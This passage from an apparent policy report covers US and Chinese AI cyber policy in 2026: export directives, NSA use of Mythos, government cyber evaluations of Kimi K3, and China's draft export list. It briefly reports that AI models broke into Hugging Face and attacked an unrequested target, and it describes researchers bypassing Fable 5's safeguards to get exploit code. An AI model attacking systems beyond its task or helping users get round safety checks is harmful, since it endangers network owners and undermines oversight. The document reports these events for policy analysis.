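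The order's strongest support for wide use is its instruction to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate", but it provides no new money for this. The grants it mentions would go to applicants developing ways to detect flaws, although Project Glasswing had already shown that people were finding flaws far faster than they could repair them. The plan to hire more specialists is closer to what the hospitals, banks and utilities need, but those specialists would work for the federal government.

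The order does not mention China, only "adversaries" and "global AI dominance". Rivalry may have shortened the review, but most of the order concerns defence and would make sense even if criminals were the only threat. Lennett quotes critics on both sides. Senator Bernie Sanders thought the order did almost nothing to protect Americans, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought it was voluntary in name only and feared that officials would use it to extend their control.

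### Reports that the NSA uses Mythos to attack

The NSA had Mythos well before CISA, the civilian agency that defends government networks, had full access to it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the NSA was already using the model in April. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that CISA had received full access about a week earlier and still had no clear guidance from the White House.

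The NSA's access to Mythos was awkward for both sides because the agency belongs to the Pentagon, which had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist in March after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In April it was unclear how the agency was using Mythos. Most other organisations with access were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* describes the NSA first doing the same, then testing Microsoft's systems.

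In early June the *Financial Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Anthropic's Claude Mythos for offensive operations. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use and adapt the model. The *Financial Times*'s sources expected Mythos to be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. The reported reason for using it was that America's adversaries would surely use similar models, so it was important to gain an advantage early.

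Several news sites repeated the story, but they all relied on one newspaper's anonymous sources. TechSpot said it was unclear whether Mythos had played any part in live campaigns, and TechRepublic wrote only that the NSA had begun "exploring" offensive uses. The NSA almost certainly had the model and probably studied how to attack with it, since finding ways into foreign networks is a large part of its job. There is no public evidence that the agency has used the model to break into one.

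### The directive of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent it a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)).

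This was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Businesses that had built Fable 5 into their products lost access even if all their staff were American, although they could switch to an older Claude model. The limits also disrupted the government's own work. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 by 24 June.

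The immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, and all eight that it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the bypass gave China nothing that its own companies could not already supply. Anthropic was defending its product, but anyone with access to these models could repeat the comparison.

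In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). That is good evidence of rivalry, but Lutnick also had a legal reason to cite that risk. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that one of the two rules he relied on applies only where there is a risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

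Some critics suspected a political motive, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release only days before the ban. That would suggest that either Amazon's report alarmed officials or different parts of the government disagreed. The government also restored access quickly, which is harder to explain if it only wanted to punish the company.

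Fear of Chinese spies was reasonable after the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code. But its operators had lied about who they were, and a rule based on nationality mainly stops people who are truthful about theirs. The directive also treated a Canadian hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence officer.

The directive's legal basis was also uncertain. The Commerce Department had said in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift it, and two Democratic and two Republican members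 of the House demanded an explanation in a letter published by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. Only American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure regained access to the model at that stage. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after a 19-day absence. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests from customers doing ordinary programming.

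Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. It warned that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, no company could release a frontier model. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The scale measures how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could learn it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if weaker models could do the same work. Companies have an interest in a scale that makes their own failures look small, but an agreed scale would still be better than deciding without one.

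### The August framework

The June directive applied only to Anthropic, but it influenced other companies. On 26 June another developer, evidently OpenAI, said that it had shown the government its next models and was releasing them first to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. On 21 July Google said that it had given the government early access to a cyber model.

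Officials were meant to turn such arrangements into a regular process by 1 August. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), they reviewed a draft on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

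There may be good reasons to keep the cyber tests secret, but those reasons do not obviously apply to the review procedure. A small developer cannot prepare for a review whose terms it has never seen, and a hospital cannot tell when it might get a model the government is holding. Secrecy also makes it hard to know how voluntary the process is, and what happened to Anthropic in June may discourage companies from declining to take part.

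By late August a testing programme existed, with the NSA in a leading role. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director did not name the companies taking part. The framework has therefore had some practical effect, though the public cannot tell how many models have gone through it or whether it has delayed any.

### Allies and the GPS precedent

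Allied countries lost access to Fable 5 without notice, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. In January 2025, the Biden administration had issued a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models, with preferential access for eighteen close allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. The June 2026 directive at first contained no exception for allies.

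The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argued that customers in Europe and Asia were now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that cheap Chinese open-weight models would benefit. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also predicted that some countries would turn to China. Both are forecasts, and businesses choosing a model will consider price and quality as well as the risk of another ban. Still, the ban gave every foreign customer a reason to keep a second supplier, even though competition with China was the justification for it.

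Woodward and Rogoyski compare the directive with American control of satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility persuaded Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. The three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski think American promises are even less credible for AI, because the models belong to companies that also answer to shareholders and creditors.

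The comparison with navigation systems helps explain why allies want an alternative, but it is weaker evidence that they can build one. A navigation system keeps its value for many years, whereas the best AI model may look ordinary a year later. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of the leading models multiplies by between 2 and 3.5 each year. At those rates, staying at the frontier would cost from 32 to more than 500 times as much after five years. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

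A country that accepts being somewhat behind has much better options, because any given level of performance gets cheaper every year. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries run models on computers in their own territory, which gives them control over their data and how they use the model, even if someone else trained it. They also suggest keeping open-weight models in reserve, pooling resources with neighbours, training and retaining specialists, and negotiating guarantees of access. They want countries to keep investing in basic security too, because most successful intrusions still use familiar weaknesses.

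These measures protect against different dangers. A guarantee gives access to the best model, but a future president could break it. An open-weight model keeps working whatever the US government or the model's developer decides, but it may be several months behind, and China could stop releasing new ones. Basic security helps in either case, and a country that installs patches quickly depends less on having the best model.

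### The race as an argument against regulation

Trump's remark in May belongs to a wider argument that rules on AI help China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the race. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, cites Vice President Vance's warning in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry, and similar appeals to competition from OpenAI and Google. That year the House passed a ten-year ban on state laws regulating AI, which supporters said was needed to beat China, but the ban did not become law.

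Abiri identifies three assumptions behind the argument: that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that moving fast without rules makes a country safer. Abiri challenges the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and the second by citing companies that found clear rules helpful and environmental standards that encouraged better cars. Abiri's objection to the third is that fast development without safeguards gives hostile states and criminals better tools for hacking and propaganda, and might eventually help them make biological weapons.

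Strong evidence supports the first assumption, including AISI's measurements of cyber capability. The second point is weaker. A car company can redesign an engine to meet a standard and sell a better product, but a 90-day waiting period only delays an AI developer. Graylin and Rosenwasser nevertheless agree that the United States can regulate AI at home without stifling competition. They add that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, which counts against the June directive as much as against deregulation.

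The argument against delay is that it gives China the lead. This argument gets stronger as the gap narrows, because a one-month delay uses up a quarter of a four-month lead but only about 4% of a two-year lead. But a shorter lead is also worth less, unless it can become decisive. If the main aim is to gain time to repair hospitals' software, the value of an extra month depends on what the hospitals would do with it.

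The interruptions of 2026 were fairly short compared with a lead over China of four to seven months. OpenAI's limited release lasted 13 days, or 6 to 11% of that lead, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, or 9 to 16%. These figures exclude the time companies spent preparing for reviews and the effect of uncertainty on their plans, but neither episode gave China the lead.

Fear of China does not always lead people to favour fewer rules or more secrecy. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, observes that China is catching up but concludes that Washington should make AI more open. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a trade-off between safety and progress and argues that the ban on Fable 5 exposed the lack of a proper federal law. The administration used the rivalry in May to justify less government involvement and in June to justify the most severe restriction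 it had ever imposed on an AI model. Because the same argument was used for opposite policies within about three weeks, it is little help in predicting which policy a government will choose.

### Slowing the frontier and talking to China

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its successors. His other reason was that the models that broke into Hugging Face had attacked a target nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of such models could take over computers across the whole internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

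The plan has three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators access like an employee's, so that they could check how it trains its models and whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination raise legal problems. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify compliance. Amodei thought that an extra year or two for safety research would greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States could keep its lead during a coordinated slowdown.

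In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, admit evaluators and slow the pace of development. Its speed limits were meant to stop AI from improving itself without adequate human control. Amodei rejected a complete pause as neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, and wanted to keep export controls on China. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but the industry-wide limits remained a proposal.

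The first step won some support from the government and from other companies. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's term for very advanced AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Amodei considered it a step in the same direction. The companies did not agree to build AI more slowly, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* described the White House as still considering whether to make it binding.

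People who share Trump's concern about the lead have an obvious objection to the second step: limits that bind only democratic countries would let China catch up. Amodei answers that the democracies are far enough ahead to slow down somewhat, and that chip controls help preserve their lead. With a lead of a few months, they could not slow down much. Competitors may also suspect that a leading company wants to freeze the industry while it is ahead, and Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of this before. Anthropic's readiness to admit evaluators before anyone else does is some evidence of sincerity, but admitting them is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down alone.

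In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, hostile teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Evaluators could therefore make a race riskier by revealing how close each company is to a breakthrough. They would do better to publish whether a company honours its safety promises but keep its technical progress confidential.

The third step depends on talks that have so far produced few details. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Trump said in May that he and President Xi Jinping had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails" on AI, including in cyber security. Less than two weeks later, Trump postponed his own executive order because he feared losing the lead over China. In September, during a state visit by Xi, the White House announced steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents and further cooperation. The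 two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not say what these would be.

Tech Policy Press published an argument that regular dialogue could help the American and Chinese governments step back from their contest over models. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might well take it for a deliberate attack. A hotline is a modest start, but it would allow a quick explanation that could prevent a crisis, without either country having to slow its research.

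## China: wide release, domestic adoption and new limits

American politicians tend to describe competition over AI as a single race to build the best model. Analysts commonly argue that the United States focuses on the frontier while China focuses on diffusion, by getting good-enough models into factories, phones and government offices. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) attributes the difference to constraints on Chinese industry and to the government's priorities. This view fits official Chinese policy fairly well, but it fits Chinese companies less well because several of them are trying to match the best American models.

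### The AI Plus plan

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus" to spread AI through science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan set a target of more than 70% "penetration" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) by 2027, and over 90% by 2030. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for faster adoption, but set no such targets.

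The targets are hard to interpret because it is unclear what "penetration" measures. If it counts phones with an AI assistant, China could reach 70% as people replaced their old phones, without hospitals or other organisations changing how they work. If it means the share of organisations that rely on agents every day, reaching 70% in two years would be much faster than the adoption of electricity. A numerical target also gives local officials a reason to count generously.

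The plan supports frontier development as well as diffusion. It calls for better basic models, more computing power and a stronger open-source community.

Deploying AI widely does not necessarily make a country's networks safer, because every new agent is another program with flaws. 360, a large Chinese security company, found 23 flaws in the open-source agent OpenClaw and ten products derived from it, 12 of them rated high severity or worse, according to *360发布AI安全报告* (2026), a company announcement on the business news site Caijing. 360 warned that a flaw in shared software can spread to every product built on it. The company sells protection against such flaws, but the warning is reasonable. A country that meets its adoption targets without improving its patching could become more exposed to attack.

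### Why Chinese companies publish their weights

*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that in 2025, for the first time, people downloaded Chinese open models more often than American ones. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on it. Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because a single copy may sit idle or serve a million customers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to find out how people use these models before making policy about them.

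Cheung and Wang see the releases as part of a national strategy. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai to help developing countries get access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt China's open models will naturally accept its technical standards too. Open weights also matter for security within China, because a ministry or bank can run its own copy of a model offline on secret data.

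A shortage of chips may also explain why Chinese developers publish their models' weights. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training AI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power. When a company publishes a model's weights, others can run the model at their own expense, so the company can win foreign users without having enough chips to serve them. Developers elsewhere may also improve the model for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adjust their products to run it well.

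Companies also have commercial reasons to release models openly. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), said the company's flagship model was closed in 2024. Zhipu changed its mind after DeepSeek released its R1 model openly in early 2025, because it saw that a developer could become famous by giving a model away and then earn money from related services. Li added that American customers would not trust a Chinese company that offered only remote access.

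The timing supports the commercial explanation, since Zhipu changed course after a competitor's success and R1 came out months before AI Plus. Companies under the same government and facing the same chip shortage have also made different choices. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but kept Qwen 3 Max closed. Chinese media reported a disagreement in January 2026 between Alibaba's engineers, who wanted to publish everything, and its managers, who wanted revenue from paid access. The government has allowed and encouraged open releases, but it does not seem to have ordered them.

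Rivalry still had an important indirect effect through American chip controls. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites a Brookings commentary for the claim that the controls and tighter finance led Chinese developers to focus on efficiency and gaining users. If so, a policy meant to protect America's lead at the frontier helped push Chinese companies towards wide release.

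### Chinese companies at the frontier

Chinese companies that release their models widely may still pursue the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Forkast (2026). It ranked first on a leaderboard for coding the visible parts of websites, based on blind tests by developers. Eight months earlier, CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had judged the company's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model but only modestly better than DeepSeek's V3.1. CAISI also noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were competing at the domestic frontier.

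*DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) mentions a report that DeepSeek raised $15 billion in October from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that in November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which the company says rivals the best American models, and did not publish the weights.

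The two countries therefore differ mostly in the access their developers give to models. Leading American developers usually keep their model weights private, whereas several leading Chinese developers publish theirs. Both groups use a great deal of computing power to build better models and want as many users as possible.

### Training on the answers of American models

American companies say that some of China's progress comes from copying their models through distillation. A developer distils a strong model by asking it many questions and training a weaker model on the answers, which is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones, which is uncontroversial.

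OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, these figures show how much the companies queried its models, but not how much the companies' own models learned from the answers. Both accusers compete with these companies and favour restrictions that would hurt them. The charge is still plausible, because distillation works and the companies had an obvious reason to use it. But copying probably doesn't explain everything, because building and training a model with trillions of parameters takes considerable skill, whatever text is used.

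Kimi K3's abilities are uneven, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain why it is so much weaker than its American rivals at exploiting software flaws. This could be because American models on general release refuse most requests for attacks, so a model trained on their answers learns little about attacking. Chinese developers might also have spent less effort on this skill.

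The dispute also affects the argument about delaying the release of American models. The more Chinese developers rely on distillation, the less a delay helps them catch up, and the stronger the case for withholding a model.

Some American writers want sanctions and prosecutions. According to a reply in Lawfare, such measures restrict what Chinese developers can get but do not change their incentives, and Chinese cities were offering subsidies at the same time, including Beijing's vouchers for computing power. Chip controls may even strengthen the incentive to copy, because distillation saves computing power.

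### What Kimi K3 could do to a network

The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 together before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July and covers two kinds of test.

The first, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages, and scores how far the model gets towards a working exploit. An early stage is crashing the browser. Later stages are reading and changing its memory, then redirecting what it does. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target.

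The second is AISI's simulated company network, where the attack takes 32 steps across about twenty machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 (best open-weight model in June) | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
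| Flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | – | 20 on average |
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 performed clearly worse than the American models and clearly better than the best earlier open-weight model. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a user would have got about as much help from it as the testers did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer of those models would have got much less help than the table suggests.

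UK AISI and CAISI call the results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber capability rests on ExploitBench alone. ExploitBench starts from a known flaw, so it does not measure how well a model finds new ones, which is the skill defenders most need. The simulated network had no defenders and deliberately included a route for an attacker, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

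The number of attempts was small too. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between less than 1% and about 45%. Still, even a low rate can be useful to an attacker who is free to keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 61% chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts, about the same as a single attempt by a model with a 60% success rate. A weaker model that costs little to run could therefore do nearly as much harm as the best one on a network that nobody watches, but eight failed attempts would probably reveal the attacker to an alert security team.

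Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, four days after the assessment appeared. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that this changes little, because most people lack the computers to run such models on a dangerous scale. This is partly right, since even at half a byte per parameter, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. But a criminal group can rent suitable machines by the hour, and it needs only one copy of the model to attack many hospitals.

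### How far open models are behind

AISI estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. The estimate came partly from new tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose as candidates for the best open-weight model at the time. Both are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is now largely a gap between Chinese and American models.

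Later estimates are similar. The research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). These figures are much smaller than the two years that Liang mentioned to investors, but he was talking about the effect of having less computing power. The gap also depends on the test, and easier tests can make a follower look closer than it is. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack about three months after Mythos first did, but it never reached the top level of ExploitBench.

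Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement over that model.

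The result suggests that much of a model's hacking skill comes from general programming ability, which a developer cannot remove without making the model less useful. Leaving attack material out of the training data should be harder to undo than training a model to refuse requests, because the model has less knowledge of attacks for a user to draw out. But Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with enough computing power can train the model further on the missing material.

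Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that by 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. If its cyber skills are anywhere near as close, defenders with early access to an American model have less time than AISI's estimate implied.

### Beijing's response to Mythos

Chinese officials have worried about the cyber capability of American AI models. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a warning in the journal of China's internet regulator. He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capability (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen wrote that some countries could now quickly find many flaws and link them into complete attacks, and that this put China's critical infrastructure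 at serious risk.

The minister did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, nor did he discuss China's own cyber operations. His ministry benefits when others see the threat as serious. Even so, his naming a rival's models in public is good evidence that rivalry shapes how the government sees AI. But as in the United States, the same fear could justify different policies, such as building a Chinese equivalent, keeping Chinese models within China or patching software faster.

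AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Mythos prompted several Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. The company 360 has developed two systems, Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen. In June it argued that finding flaws with AI was becoming a strategic capability and that China needed systems under its own control.

360 also described an alternative to relying on the best model, in which a company combines a weaker model with security experts' knowledge, records of real attacks and automatic checks on the model's findings. This suits a country that is short of chips, though it depends on having skilled people. 360 said that its flaw-finding agent had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3%. The agent found 13 zero-days in Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, and the project had confirmed 12 and repaired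 five. These are the company's own figures, and they suggest that China has the same shortage of people to check and repair flaws that slowed Project Glasswing.

People in China also kept using American models, as in the 2025 espionage campaign. Days before Chen's article, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates in Hunan, had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product.

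### From private talks to a draft list

The government had been discussing limits on Chinese models for months. At a discussion held by China's Supreme People's Court in May, the law scholar Chen Bing suggested regulating models in tiers. Developers would only have to register basic models, but would need a security assessment and an export licence for frontier ones. They would generally not publish the weights of models vital to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a ban on publishing weights that people could use to find flaws in computer systems.

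By July the Commerce Ministry was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of model weights while still letting foreign customers use the models remotely, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. Another aim was to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's technology and its most promising start-ups. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026) stressed that these were only talks, and that the tiers were a scholar's idea that no official rule had adopted.

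On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Commerce Ministry explained the draft in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of questions and answers on the Phoenix news site. Stan adds less certain details from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster.

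| Technology or activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| AI technology for generating and altering malicious code | Export ban |
| Large models trained on what the state classes as "core data" | Export ban |
| Agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Export ban |
| AI technology that helps people find software flaws | Licence |
| Large models above certain limits, or trained on "important data" | Licence |
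| Publishing AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Running a restricted model in the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Selling access to a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface | No licence |
| Technology that is already public | No licence |

Yuyuan Tantian reported that the limits apply to large models that used more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, have more than 2 trillion parameters, or rank among the ten most capable in the world. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it would exceed the size limit if it were new. Under the draft, Moonshot could still get an automatic licence to publish such a model. The ministry said this licence would take effect almost as soon as a company reported the export.

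The draft is therefore much milder than the download ban some people expected in July. It is nearly the reverse of the American directive of June, which stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's models remotely. Chinese companies could keep selling remote access freely, because the technology stays in China. The strictest rules cover attack tools and models connected with the state.

The hardest question is what counts as technology for generating malicious code. Almost any frontier model can write some, and Kimi K3 attempted exploits when the testers asked. Applying the ban to general models could stop most open releases, but models like Kimi K3 could continue to spread if it covered only specialised tools. The promise of automatic licences for open-source AI suggests that officials will apply the ban narrowly, though they could change their minds as models improve.

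The ministry said that the list was not aimed at any country and was partly meant to prevent misuse by hostile groups. It also pointed out that other major economies already restrict such exports. Concerns about misuse and competition probably both played a part, since an attack tool could harm China as well as its rivals, and the reported wish to keep start-ups out of Western control is plainly about competition.

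One part of the policy took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list, including by licensing it for use abroad. Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration. According to TMTPost's *MINIMAX：完成近期已发布及预期将发布模型的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026), MiniMax confirmed its registration to the Hong Kong stock exchange and said that it covered recent models and some it had not yet released.

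Public consultation closed on 15 November. By early December the registration rule was in force, but the ministries do not appear to have published a final list, so the bans and licences were still proposals. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro during the consultation.

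## Where money, computing power and adoption go

Spending is better evidence than strategies and export lists, which show what governments say they want, of what governments and their companies actually prioritise. The spending figures are incomplete, and the best ones cover American companies.

### Research against serving customers

In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before it sells shares to the public. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year, mostly for research and development, which includes training new models (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Serving customers cost $2.4 billion, or about 27% of the total (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

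The split between R&D and serving customers had been more even in 2025. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for R&D that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI divided its computing power roughly equally between the two in 2025, after giving a larger share to R&D in 2024.

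| Developer and period | R&D, including training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Larger share than in 2025 | Smaller share than in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | 40% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Up to 73% | 27% |

Anthropic's 2026 figures are the strongest numerical evidence that a leading company favours building frontier AI over deploying it widely. OpenAI's figures do not show the same preference, though they are older.

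Use of AI models can grow even while a developer spends a smaller share of its computing budget on serving customers. Anthropic's share fell, but its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was only 2.35 times as high. Each dollar spent on serving them therefore brought in about six times as much revenue. More efficient models, busier machines and higher profit margins could all have contributed.

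A falling R&D share can also be misleading. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 386,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. Half of the later capacity would be more than twice the entire earlier capacity, so OpenAI could shift towards serving users and still greatly increase the computing power it uses for research.

R&D also includes more than building the next model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, report that companies use most of their R&D computing power on experiments, on generating training data and on models they never release. Some of that work makes models cheaper to run, which makes wide deployment easier. Denain and Wu draw partly on documents that MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish when they sold shares in January 2026. No comparable information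 exists for most other Chinese developers, and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) covers only five American developers.

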